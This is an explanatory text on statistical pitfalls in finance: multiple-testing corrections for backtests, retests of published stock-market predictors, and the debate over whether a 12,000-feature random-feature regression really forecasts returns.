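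For strategies that are similar but not identical, the formula can badly underestimate how good the best one will look by luck. Nikolopoulos simulated 500 worthless strategies that all had a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The formula gave an effective number of 2.8, which implies an average winning t-statistic of 1.34, but the actual average was 2.56. With a correlation of 0.6, 40 per cent of each strategy's variance is independent of the others, so there are still 500 independent sources of luck, each scaled down by √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The largest of these alone contributes about 0.63 × 3.05 ≈ 1.9. The search inflated the winning t-statistic as much as more than 50 independent trials would have, about twenty times the number the formula gave.

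Tuning a model produces this kind of search. When Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of a boosted-tree model (a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees) on pure noise, the effective number of trials was 2.9, yet the winner looked significant in 88 per cent of runs. Using the effective number in the deflated Sharpe ratio can therefore set the hurdle far too low. The Reality Check avoids this because it works with the correlated returns directly. If a researcher needs a single number, a value between the effective number and the raw count is safer.

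### When nobody knows the number

All the corrections depend on knowing what the researcher tried, and usually nobody knows. Bailey and colleagues write in their paper on the probability of backtest overfitting that published backtests "almost never declare the number of trials". Researchers have little reason to declare it, because they are trying to publish or raise money. Economists who study published predictors assume that many failed tests went unreported, so they have proposed stricter thresholds for every new finding.

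Quantopian came unusually close to knowing how many strategies its users had tried, because its computers ran the backtests. But a count of backtests would have missed almost all of the contest winner's search. He chose his stocks with a web search, which in effect picked the best out of thousands, and he may have needed only a few backtests. Nobody could count the ideas that users dropped after looking at a chart, or the alternatives that a book's author had tried before users copied an idea from the book. Nikolopoulos adds that in machine learning the number of trials is often not even well defined, because each result shapes the next try. Programs that write and test strategies automatically make both problems worse, although they can keep a complete log.

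Someone who sees only the winning backtest can still work out how many independent worthless strategies would have to be tried for the best one to look this good on average. For a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5, it takes about 1,400 tries if the backtest covers five years and about 500,000 if it covers ten. Whether 1,400 tries is plausible depends on who did the work. A fund manager who traded one rule by hand didn't test that many, but a computer can do so in a morning.

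## Forecasting the whole stock market from published economic variables

Nobody could list all the ideas that Quantopian's users tried. Forecasts of the whole stock market are easier to audit because economists publish the variables they think predict it, and others can rebuild those variables and test them again on later data. But economists don't publish most of the variables that fail.

The usual test is a regression of the market's excess return, which economists also call the equity premium, on one variable known a period earlier:

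$$r_t = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The best-known choice of $x$ is the dividend-price ratio, the past year's dividends divided by the current price (usually in logarithms). If prices are low compared with dividends, investors expect either falling dividends or high returns. If they mostly expect high returns, $\gamma_1$ should be positive. Other candidates include interest rates, inflation, and how many new shares companies issue.

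### One market, a few long swings

A researcher who forecasts one index can make only one bet a month, without the diversification that thousands of stocks offer. Most of the variables also move slowly. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (2018) examines 12 standard variables from 1945 to 2012, and nine have a correlation above 0.95 between one month's value and the next. At 0.95, a deviation from the average takes more than a year to halve, and at 0.99 it takes almost six years. So those 816 months contain only a handful of separate periods in which prices were unusually low relative to dividends. If returns were high in those periods for some other reason, the dividend-price ratio would still appear to predict them in the regression.

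Some economists forecast returns over several years instead, since the effect of a slowly changing variable can build up. But the 80 years from 1926 to 2005 contain only 16 separate five-year returns. Researchers can get more observations by letting the five-year periods overlap, but two returns that share 59 of their 60 months are nearly identical.

Slow-moving variables built from prices also bias the estimated slope, a problem Robert Stambaugh analysed in 1999. In any finite sample, the dividend-price ratio tends to return towards its sample average, mostly through changes in the price. A high ratio therefore tends to precede price rises within the sample even if returns are random. With 80 years of data, a year-to-year correlation of 0.9 and dividends that barely change, the estimated slope averages about 0.046 when the true slope is zero. A ratio 10 per cent above average would then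 seem to forecast an extra return of almost half a percentage point.

### The first retest

Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, ran the same tests on the best-known variables, using yearly returns from as early as 1871 and monthly returns from 1927. For the out-of-sample test, they re-estimated each regression every period using only past data and compared its squared error with that of the historical average. To allow for the Stambaugh bias, they simulated 10,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable, but the variable moved as slowly as the real one and its shocks were just as correlated with returns. They then counted how often the simulated histories gave a result as strong as the real one.

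Welch and Goyal also removed future data from one of the variables, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson's *cay*, which measures how far consumption has moved from its normal relation to wealth and income. That relation was originally estimated by a regression on the full sample, so Welch and Goyal built a second version of *cay* that used only the data available at each date.

Most of the regressions were no longer significant even in-sample, and most had predicted poorly for 30 years. Many had been significant only because of the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–1975, especially the shock itself. Out-of-sample results were also poor, and Welch and Goyal concluded that the variables would not have helped an investor time the market. Their 2004 draft went further and claimed that "not a single one" would have helped a real-world investor forecast better than the historical average.

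Campbell and Thompson objected that out-of-sample tests are weak, since even a genuine predictor can lose to the historical average for years. Welch and Goyal accept that in-sample tests are more powerful if a variable's relation to returns is stable. But nobody knows in advance whether it is, so they use the out-of-sample test to check after a variable has passed in-sample. They also argue that a weak test alone would not explain why these regressions predicted poorly late in the sample, because estimation error should do the most harm early on, when the regression has little data to learn from.

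### Restrictions and averages

Campbell and Thompson also proposed two restrictions on these regressions. The forecaster sets the estimated slope to zero if its sign is the opposite of what theory predicts. The forecaster also raises any negative forecast of the excess return to zero, because risk-averse investors would not hold stocks they expected to do worse than bills. With these restrictions, many of the regressions beat the historical average by a small margin that was still worth money to a mean-variance investor.

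The restrictions seem to help mostly by removing extreme forecasts in either direction, rather than by imposing economic theory. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, applied the floor at zero to forecasts from 46 published variables, and the median out-of-sample R² rose from −0.25 to −0.06 per cent. A ceiling at twice the historical average, which has no basis in economic theory, raised the median almost as much, to −0.09 per cent. With both limits the median was −0.01 per cent, so the typical forecast was about as good as the historical average.

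In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) argue that forecasters should run a separate regression for each variable and average the forecasts, because they don't know which model is right and the right one changes over time. They report that the combined forecasts are significantly and consistently better than the historical average over time.

A rule of thumb that Guo and Wachter derive helps to explain why this could work. The expected out-of-sample R² of a one-variable regression is about $s - 1/T$, where $s$ is the true R² and $T$ is the number of months used to fit it. They estimate that $s$ averages 0.14 per cent across the 46 variables. With 20 years of data, $1/T$ is 0.42 per cent, so a typical variable should score about −0.28 per cent even though it has real signal. Now take $N$ such variables, uncorrelated with each other. A simple average of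 their forecasts divides each slope by $N$, and its expected score is

$$2s - \frac{1}{N}\left(s + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

For 15 variables that is +0.24 per cent. One regression on all 15 would score about −4.2 per cent, because the estimation errors would add up in full. Averaging is another form of shrinkage.

Averaging helps less with real variables because they overlap. The dividend-price ratio and the dividend yield (the same dividends divided by the previous period's price) are almost identical, and averaging 15 copies of one forecast would leave the score at −0.28. Averaging also needs reasonably good forecasts to start with. In *Do Cross-Sectional Predictors Contain Systematic Information?*, Engelberg, McLean and colleagues averaged features that rank individual stocks, each across companies, and used the results to forecast the market. They found only weak evidence that this works.

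### Forty-six variables, extended to 2021

Economists kept publishing new predictors after 2008, so Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. They tested 29 variables from 26 newer papers, plus the original 17, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in-sample. Half of the remainder did poorly out-of-sample, and a small number performed well in both tests.

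The original papers had mostly reported their results correctly. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, which describes a draft of the study, the team reproduced the findings of all but two, and those two had data problems. The new test was also lenient, because the extended samples still contained the years of data in which the original researchers had discovered their variables. The team wrote that a predictor only had to not "screw up" badly in the few added years.

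The table gives results from *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), an earlier version with data to 2020. Each slope is the change in return, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the variable. The first five rows are the variables UCLA Anderson Review lists as the best, and the last three are well-known variables that failed.

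| Variable | Return forecast | t-statistic | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate accruals | Year | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 12.82% | 16.68% |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | Year | −3.40 | −6.02 | −4.48 | 11.91% | 4.86% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | Quarter | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.90% | 2.26% |
| Bank credit standards | Quarter | −1.65 | −2.20 | −1.24 | 4.52% | 2.61% |
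| Treasury-bill rate | Month | −1.71 | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| Dividend-price ratio | Month | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.14% | −0.12% |
| Variance risk premium | Month | 0.12 | 1.03 | −0.08 | 0.03% | −8.88% |
| *cay* | Quarter | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | 0.17% | −11.57% |

The in-sample t-statistic on the longer sample identifies variables whose apparent predictive power depended on the years originally studied. The in-sample R² is much less useful on its own, because a regression with a slope always fits its training data at least as well as the average does. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that every standard predictor beat the historical mean in-sample, with training periods of 42 and 54 months, but variables with no predictive power would have done so too.

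Comparing the two halves of the sample reveals relations that changed. The slope on *cay* went from 2.64 to −0.54, so a forecaster who relied on the first half would have bet the wrong way in the second. The comparison can't detect luck spread evenly over the sample. If a variable has a t-statistic of 2 over the full period and its true slope never changed, the slopes in the two halves will have opposite signs only about 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the true slope is zero. The comparison works on published variables because the luck in their results is concentrated in the years researchers searched.

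Some variables pass both checks and still fail out-of-sample. One that Kelly and Pruitt published in 2013 has a t-statistic of 3.44 and a positive slope in both halves, but its monthly out-of-sample R² is −2.21 per cent. The relation may be real, but a forecaster estimating it as the data arrived would have made worse predictions than by using the historical average.

The last check is whether a timing strategy would have made money. The team used each variable to decide when to buy the market and when to sell it short, in four versions, and compared the results with buying and holding stocks. Half of the variables lost money in the simplest version. None of the best five beat buy-and-hold by a significant margin in any version.

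### How solid the survivors are

Accruals are the part of company earnings that has not yet arrived as cash. The positive slope in the table means that high accruals were followed by higher market returns the next year, although UCLA Anderson Review describes the opposite relation. An out-of-sample R² of 16.68 per cent is suspiciously large. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, it would have nearly tripled the return of an investor who timed the market. It is also based on only about 40 yearly returns, because the t-statistic and R² together imply a sample of roughly 60 and the test starts 20 years in. Most of the performance came from forecasting the 2000–2002 fall after the technology boom.

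The other variables have weaknesses too. Strong consumption growth at the end of a year tends to be followed by poor returns the next year, and three of the four timing strategies using this variable beat buy-and-hold, but only slightly. Loose credit standards also tend to be followed by poor returns, but much of that variable's success came in its first four years. The investment-to-capital ratio predicted returns badly from 1975 to 1998 and has improved since. The Treasury-bill rate did poorly in the timing strategies, and its t-statistic, like that of credit standards, is below 2.

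Five survivors out of 46 is also not many more than chance would produce. Guo and Wachter likewise count five variables with a t-statistic above 2, and note that two or three would exceed 2 by chance if the variables were random and independent.

Small choices in the analysis can change whether a variable appears to predict the market. Welch and colleagues list two versions of the yearly regression on corporate cash flow, one with an out-of-sample R² of −7.34 per cent and the other with +5.16 per cent. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) uses market forecasting to show how much such choices matter, and calls the debate over predictability "likely impossible to settle".

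Hull Tactical's *Just One More Thing* (2024) accepts the study's methods but disputes its pessimism. The firm has a stake in the answer because it sells a fund that times the market. The firm argues that some variables did work, and that even good ones can do badly for long periods, as stocks did between the start of 2000 and the start of 2013, when the S&P 500 was no higher than where it began. The point about long bad periods is true, but it could also be used to defend a worthless variable.

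### Whether the score is at fault

Guo and Wachter make a more serious case for the variables. By their rule of thumb, a predictor with a true R² of 0.14 per cent has a negative expected score even with 500 months of training data, because the penalty at that length is 0.20 per cent. They also simulated 46 predictors that all had real predictive power, with stable slopes and about as much in-sample predictability as the published variables. In the typical simulation, the average out-of-sample R² was still negative, at −0.22 per cent. With five times as much data, it was well above zero.

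They suggest judging each variable by a portfolio instead:

1. Each month, subtract the variable's past average from its current value, and hold the market in proportion to the difference.
2. Reverse the bet if it has lost money up to that date.
3. Scale the position to aim for a volatility of 5 per cent a month, with limits on borrowing.

The portfolio depends on the direction of the relation but not its size. Suppose a regression forecasts a return 3 points above average and the actual return is 1 point above. The regression's squared error is 4, against 1 for the historical average, so the out-of-sample R² falls even though a portfolio that bought the market made money.

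Across the 46 variables, these portfolios had an average alpha of 0.16 per cent a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market would have earned. The gain for each variable is small, equivalent to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.11 on a portfolio with 5 per cent monthly volatility. A single portfolio that averaged all the available ones had a t-statistic of 2.87, which is probably the better guide to the strength of the evidence, since all 46 are bets on the same market.

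Guo and Wachter also say that buy-and-hold was the wrong benchmark for the timing strategies Goyal and colleagues tested. Stocks usually go up, so a strategy that is out of the market half the time will often earn less than the market, even if it is useful to someone who already owns stocks. This argument seems right for investors deciding whether to add a timing strategy to their stocks, but not for those deciding whether to replace an index fund with one.

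Selection could still explain a positive average, because journals publish variables that worked. Guo and Wachter therefore tested the variables on years before the original papers' samples began, which had not been searched. The alphas in those years were somewhat higher than in the original samples, which is hard to explain by luck. After publication, they were close to zero. Guo and Wachter infer that traders read the papers and competed the profits away. This would also fit Welch and Goyal's finding that the regressions failed late in the sample, although many of those failures began in the 1970s, before most of the papers existed.

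*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) puts less weight on decay. It finds only six of 21 market predictors significant at the 5 per cent level in the extended samples, and argues that the other predictors' p-values are so large that a decline in later years can explain little of their weakness. If so, much of the original evidence was weak to begin with.

Both readings lead to the same advice about published variables, which Guo and Wachter say investors should not trade on. The readings differ on a variable that an investor has found privately, with evidence as good as that in a published paper. Guo and Wachter think such a variable may be worth trading on, but they take the results of Goyal and colleagues to imply that it is not.

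## Twelve thousand random features trained on twelve months of returns

Most of the regressions that Welch and Goyal tested fit a straight line between one variable and the next return, but the true relation could be more complicated. For example, a high dividend-price ratio might matter only when interest rates are low, and a straight line through either variable would miss that. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that a forecaster who doesn't know the shape of the relation should fit the largest model a computer can handle, even if it has far more parameters than there are months of data. Their main example trains a model with 12,000 features on a single year of monthly returns.

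This seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, in which one feature with an R² of 1 per cent needs about 400 months of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. At least six papers had already challenged the findings by August 2025, according to Brown (2025) in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. Bryan Kelly, a professor at Yale, also works for the investment firm AQR Capital Management, so the argument has commercial interest as well.

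### From 15 variables to 12,000 features

The raw material is 14 of the variables from the Welch and Goyal dataset, plus the previous month's market return. Kelly and colleagues turn them into what are known as random Fourier features:

1. Draw 15 random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and use them as weights to add up the 15 variables into one number.
2. Double that number, then take its sine and its cosine. This gives two features.
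3. Repeat 6,000 times with new random weights.

A weighted sum of enough such features can approximate any smooth function of the 15 variables, so the method suits a forecaster who doesn't know the shape of the relation between them and returns. The random weights stay fixed, and ridge regression estimates one slope per feature. The model is therefore a neural network with a random first layer and a fitted second layer.

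Each month, the researcher fits the slopes on the previous 12 months, forecasts the next month's return, and holds the market in proportion to the forecast (selling it short if the forecast is negative). Kelly and colleagues did this for many numbers of features and many ridge penalties, including the ridgeless limit, and averaged the results over 1,000 sets of random weights.

Performance on US returns from 1926 to 2020 improved as the number of features grew. Kelly and colleagues report that the annualized Sharpe ratio exceeded the market's by roughly 0.47, with a t-statistic near 3. The out-of-sample R² was far below zero for most models. The strategies mostly avoided short positions and reduced their holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

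The 0.47 is probably the strategy's own Sharpe ratio, not a gain over the market's. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports a ratio of 0.4 for the strategy. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replicates the method and finds 0.40 without a penalty and 0.46 with a large one. The market's ratio was 0.51, so an investor choosing only one of the two would have earned a slightly better risk-adjusted return from an index fund.

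The strategy looks better as an addition to an index fund, because its returns differ from the market's. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) reproduces the published information ratio of 0.30. The information ratio here is the strategy's alpha divided by the standard deviation of the part of its return that the market doesn't explain. Adding the strategy to the market in the best proportion would have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about $\sqrt{0.51^2+0.30^2} \approx 0.59$.

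### Double descent

When the number of features equals the number of months, the regression can fit every training return exactly, including the noise, and its forecasts on new data are wild. As more features are added past that point, the error on new data falls again, contrary to the textbook expectation that a model this large will fail badly. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because the error first falls as a too-simple model improves, rises to a peak where parameters equal observations, and then falls a second time. A model that fits its training data perfectly and still forecasts well shows "benign overfitting".

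A simple example shows why the error falls. The training data consist of a single month in which the return was 1 and every feature equalled 1. With one feature, the slope has to be 1. With two features, any two slopes that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and ridgeless regression chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.5 and 0.5. With 12,000 features, every slope is 1/12,000. If each feature is randomly +1 or −1 in a new month, the one-feature forecast is either +1 or −1, while the 12,000-feature forecast is typically within 0.01 of zero because the random signs nearly cancel. The extra features shrink the forecast as a ridge penalty would, even though the penalty is zero.

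Guo and colleagues point out that double descent appears even when the features contain no signal. If the features are independent normal draws that have nothing to do with returns, the error that the regression adds can be calculated exactly. It averages $P/(T-P-1)$ times the noise variance when the number of features $P$ is comfortably below the number of months $T$, and $T/(P-T-1)$ times when it is comfortably above. For 12 months of data:

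| Number of worthless features | Added squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | no finite average |
| 14 | 12 |
| 24 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 0.001 |

The model with 12,000 worthless features does a hundred times better than the model with one because its forecasts are almost exactly zero. A falling error is therefore not evidence that a large model has found a real signal.

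The case for complexity also requires that small models leave out some of the signal. In the theory of Kelly and colleagues, the predictable part of returns is spread evenly over a very large number of features, so each feature added to a small model brings in a little more signal. The average return of the timing strategy therefore keeps rising with the number of features, while its volatility falls once features outnumber months, so its Sharpe ratio rises too. Near the volatility peak, this requires a ridge penalty. If the model already contains every relevant feature, the result reverses. The Sharpe ratio is then lower when returns depend on more features, because more slopes must be estimated from the same few months of data.

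### How a strategy can profit with a negative R²

As in Guo and Wachter's example, the R² punishes oversized forecasts even when their direction is right. The Sharpe ratio doesn't, because it stays the same if every position doubles. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between forecast and return, and let $k$ be the standard deviation of the forecast divided by that of the return. If both average zero, the R² measured against a forecast of zero is

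$$R^2 = 2\rho k - k^2$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the best choice is $k = 0.1$, which gives an R² of 1 per cent. If the forecasts are five times too large, $k$ is 0.5 and the R² is −15 per cent. Holding the market in proportion to either forecast gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.35.

The calculation only works if the forecasts are too large by a constant factor. When the number of features is close to the number of months, the size of the forecasts varies greatly from month to month, a few huge positions dominate the record, and the Sharpe ratio falls sharply. So Kelly and colleagues are right that a negative R² doesn't rule out a profitable strategy. But because the R² is negative, their evidence rests on the profits of one strategy in one market over 90 years, with a t-statistic of about 3.

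### A weighted average of twelve returns

Nagel, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, worked out what the regression is doing with its 12 months of data. Put the features in a table $Z$, with one row for each training month and one column for each feature. Write $r$ for the 12 training returns and $z_t$ for the current values of the features. If there are more features than months, the ridgeless forecast is

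$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_t' r, \qquad w_t' = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}$$

The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. The weights $w_t$ depend only on the features and measure how closely each past month resembles the current one. This holds for any ridgeless regression with more features than observations.

Random Fourier features allow a further simplification. With thousands of them, the similarity between two months is almost exactly a function of $d$, the distance between the two months' values of the original 15 variables:

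$$\text{similarity} \approx e^{-2d^2}$$

This function is called a Gaussian kernel, and the 2 in the exponent comes from the doubling in step 2. The 12,000 features no longer appear in it, so a researcher could get nearly the same forecast from the 15 variables and a 12-by-12 table of similarities. Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature within the training window, and Nagel has no exact formula for that version. But a slightly shifted kernel forecast has a correlation of 0.93 with theirs.

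Take a training window of just three months. Suppose that the squared distance from the current month to last month is 0.2, to the month before 0.5, and to the month before that 1.0. The kernel gives similarities of 0.67, 0.37 and 0.14. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. If the returns in those months were 2, −1 and 3 per cent, the forecast is

$$0.57 \times 2 - 0.31 \times 1 + 0.12 \times 3 \approx 1.2 \text{ per cent}$$

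This toy version leaves out the matrix inverse, $(ZZ')^{-1}$, which stops very similar training months from counting twice. It also rescales the weights to add up to one, which the real method doesn't do.

Most of the 15 variables move slowly, so the months most similar to this one are nearly always the most recent. This makes the forecast high when recent returns were high, so trading on it amounts to momentum, or buying after recent gains. The regression would produce the same weights whether or not momentum was profitable, because they don't depend on the training returns.

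The strategy also takes smaller positions when the variables have been more volatile. If higher volatility doubled the squared distances in the example to 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0, the similarities would drop to 0.45, 0.14 and 0.02, and their sum would drop from 1.17 to 0.60. The strategy would then take a position about half as large on similar returns. Nagel thinks this is why it sold before recessions, which Kelly and colleagues had described by writing that their strategies "learn to divest". The calm periods in which the positions are large mostly fall outside recessions.

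To check the explanation, Nagel built a strategy that uses no regression. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the 15 variables over the same year. Its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7 and its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 2.4 and 0.26 for the strategy with 12,000 features. When he controlled for the simple strategy as well as the market, the complex strategy's alpha fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.9.

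Nagel's figures for the complex strategy are a little lower than the published ones because he leaves out one step. Kelly and colleagues divide each return by the market's recent volatility before forecasting it. If the expected return is constant, the divided return is predictably higher after calm periods, because the volatility it is divided by is lower. Nagel calculates that this alone produces a monthly R² of about 0.43 per cent. When he includes the step, his figures match the published ones.

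A kernel forecast is sensible when the history is long, because it can find months in past decades when the variables resembled today's and average the returns that followed. With 12 months of history, it can only compare today with the past year. The strategy did better with 12 months than with longer windows, although more data should help a method that learns from the past. Fast drift could also explain this, as it did for the short windows of Capponi and colleagues. But Nagel finds that 60-month and 120-month windows also produce a version of momentum with volatility timing.

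### Tests on artificial data

Nagel then added simulated noise to the real market returns so that gains tended to reverse over the following two months and momentum would lose money. He reran the same procedure with the 15 variables unchanged except for last month's return. The 12,000-feature strategy still bought after gains, and it had an information ratio of −0.19, with a t-statistic of −1.8. The simple momentum strategy had a t-statistic of −4.1.

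Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, say that the challenges to their work "have little bearing" on its theory or findings. According to a lecture by 양 (2025), *Virtue of Complexity*, which sets out their replies to each critic as of summer 2025, they answer this test by saying that Nagel changed the returns but not the predictors, so the predictors shouldn't be expected to capture the new pattern. This is partly fair. The added reversals have no connection to interest rates or dividends, and they create a correlation of only about −0.15 between one month's return and those of the next two months. A correlation estimated from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.3, so no method could have reliably detected the reversals in one year.

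But the same calculation applies to momentum in the real data. If a year is too short to show that gains reverse, it is also too short to show that they continue, so the strategy's success on real returns can't have come from learning momentum. A method that learned nothing from its training data should also, apart from luck, have broken even on the artificial returns, but this one appears to have lost money.

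For a second test, Nagel kept the real returns and replaced the predictors. He split each variable's monthly change into a part explained by its previous value and a surprise, flipped the sign of each surprise at random, and rebuilt the variable from the two parts. A fake interest rate made this way moves as slowly as the real one and is volatile in the same years, but it rises and falls at the wrong times. The strategy did almost as well with the fake variables. Its information ratio was 0.23, with a t-statistic of 2.2, compared with 0.26 for the real variables.

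Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test and got the opposite result. When they used fake predictors that were as persistent as the real ones and had the same correlations with each other, the forecasting power disappeared. Nagel attributes the difference to their fake predictors being equally volatile in every year, which removes the mechanism that shrinks positions in turbulent times.

Together, the two tests show that the strategy needs real information about *when* the 15 variables were volatile, but almost none about whether they were high or low. Kelly and Malamud can reasonably say that the timing of volatility is still information in the predictors. Nagel accepts that his random signs don't remove it, and that a nonlinear method could in principle use it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the original idea that the 12,000 features approximate a complicated relation between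 economic conditions and returns.

Kelly and Malamud also call the simple momentum strategy a distillation of their model, meaning a small model built afterwards to imitate a large one. The strongest version of this argument is that nobody was trading on momentum divided by the variance of 15 economic variables before 2025, and Nagel found the strategy only by studying the complex model, so an investor in 1950 couldn't have used it as a benchmark. But Nagel uses the strategy to show what the complex model does, so his argument doesn't depend on the strategy having existed earlier. He derived it from the regression formula instead of searching for something that fitted the profits.

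### How much could a year of data teach?

Nagel also calculated what the method could earn in the kind of market the theory describes. He assumed that the researcher has exactly the right features, all uncorrelated, with the signal spread evenly across them. With 12,000 features, 12 months of data and the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues use in their own numerical example, the yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.017. Even without noise, it would be only about 0.10, because 12 observations determine the slopes in only 12 of 12,000 directions and so recover about a thousandth of the signal. With 1,200 features and no noise, the Sharpe ratio reaches the observed 0.3, but real returns are nearly all noise.

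These limits assume uncorrelated features, which makes them too strict for the real case. The actual features all come from 15 variables, which leaves far fewer than 12,000 directions that matter. But variables that barely change within a year give the regression even less to learn from than 12 unrelated months would.

The empirical results don't settle how many features are useful. The theory in *Virtue of Complexity* sets no limit, but *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that the measured benefits vanish beyond 50 features per month of training data, or 600 in total. Nagel reads the original results as improving until somewhere between 100 and 1,000 features per month.

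### Averaging over random draws

Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that nobody could have earned the published Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights. An investor could trade on one set, or could average the 1,000 forecasts and trade on the result, but no portfolio earns the average of 1,000 Sharpe ratios. With 12,000 features the distinction makes little difference, because every set gives nearly the same forecast. With a handful of features, each set gives a different and noisy forecast, and averaging the forecasts before trading would cancel much of the noise.

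Daniel Buncic did the averaging in that order in 2025. Performance no longer rose with complexity, and simple models had the higher Sharpe ratios. Kelly and Malamud reply that the average of a thousand small models is itself a large model, so Buncic had compared complex models with other complex models. This seems right, and it fits Rapach and colleagues' finding that averaging many one-variable forecasts acts as shrinkage. Kelly and Malamud have since developed the point into an argument for what they call the virtue of ensemble complexity. They add that Buncic's simple models have much lower information ratios than the complex ones and so are less useful to someone who already owns the market.

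The remaining objection is that the rising curve in the original paper overstates the need for one enormous regression. A forecaster who averaged the forecasts of small models would have done far better than the left side of that curve suggests.

### Noisy predictors

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi studied predictors that contain measurement error. In their theory, enough error makes the Sharpe ratio fall as complexity grows, and they got the same result when they added noise to the real variables. Kelly and Malamud answer that this theory is a special case of their own, that any model will fail if someone adds enough noise to its inputs, and that results on data with artificial noise can't override results on the real data, where performance rose. The first two answers look sound. The third depends on the rise being evidence of learning, which Nagel disputes. So Cartea and colleagues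 show that complexity helps only under some conditions, but they don't explain where this strategy's profits came from.

### The missing intercept

An ordinary regression has an intercept, a constant that lets the forecast be positive on average even when the features have no predictive power. Kelly and colleagues left it out. Kelly and Malamud defend this choice by arguing that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007, and that an intercept would let the model pick up ordinary momentum, since the intercept is largely the average return over the past 12 months. They say that models with an intercept are highly correlated with momentum strategies.

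Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by recent volatility, not raw returns. These scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5, so in a regression without an intercept, the features will make up for the missing constant. They can do this easily because a feature built from slow-moving variables hardly changes within 12 months and so is nearly constant.

With an intercept, the forecast splits neatly into two parts:

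$$\hat R_{t+1} = \bar R + (s_t - \bar S)'\hat\beta$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average return over the training window, $s_t$ holds the current features, $\bar S$ their averages over the window, and $\hat\beta$ the slopes. The first part uses no features. Guo and colleagues tested each part separately, and the table shows their results for 1931 to 2020 with ridgeless regression. The last column is the t-statistic of the alpha after controlling for both the market and the strategy that trades on the 12-month average.

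| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with 12-month-average strategy | t-statistic of alpha, controlling for the market | t-statistic of alpha, controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.51 | | | |
| 12-month average return only | 0.43 | | 2.70 | |
| 12,000 features, no intercept (original method) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| 12,000 features with intercept | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
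| Feature part only | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

When the model has an intercept, most of its performance comes from the 12-month average. The features add little, and the improvement is not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues also gave the model randomly chosen blocks of feature data from other dates, which can't contain information about the returns it was predicting. Over 100 runs, the Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real features when the penalty was chosen by validation.

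The case against the original method is less complete. Its correlation with the 12-month-average strategy is only 0.38, so the two can't be the same strategy, and its alpha after both controls has a t-statistic of 1.88. That is below 2 and comes from one specification among many, but it is the best evidence this exercise leaves for Kelly and colleagues. Nagel's volatility timing may well explain the alpha, since the plain 12-month average doesn't time volatility.

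### How complex is the complex model?

Guo and colleagues argue that the number of features is the wrong measure of complexity once a regression shrinks its slopes. They prefer the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. For a ridge regression with an intercept and a penalty $z$, this is

$$\text{EDF} = 1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+z}$$

Each $d_j^2$ is the variance of the centred features along one of the independent directions in which they vary. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if its variance is much larger than the penalty, and as nearly none if it is much smaller. A linear regression on the 15 original variables, with no penalty and plenty of data, has 16 effective degrees of freedom, including one for the intercept. A model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has about one, because the penalty shrinks every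 coefficient except the intercept almost to zero.

With 12 months of data, the centred features vary in at most 11 directions, so the effective degrees of freedom can't exceed 12, however many features there are. When Guo and colleagues let past data choose the penalty, the median effective degrees of freedom was 2.5. In 48 per cent of months the procedure chose the largest penalty available, which reduces the forecast to the 12-month average. They take this as a sign that the features contain no signal, since they prove that the best penalty is infinite when there is none. This is weak evidence by itself, because each choice depended on how well the candidates forecast a single month, and a single month will often favour the largest or smallest penalty by chance.

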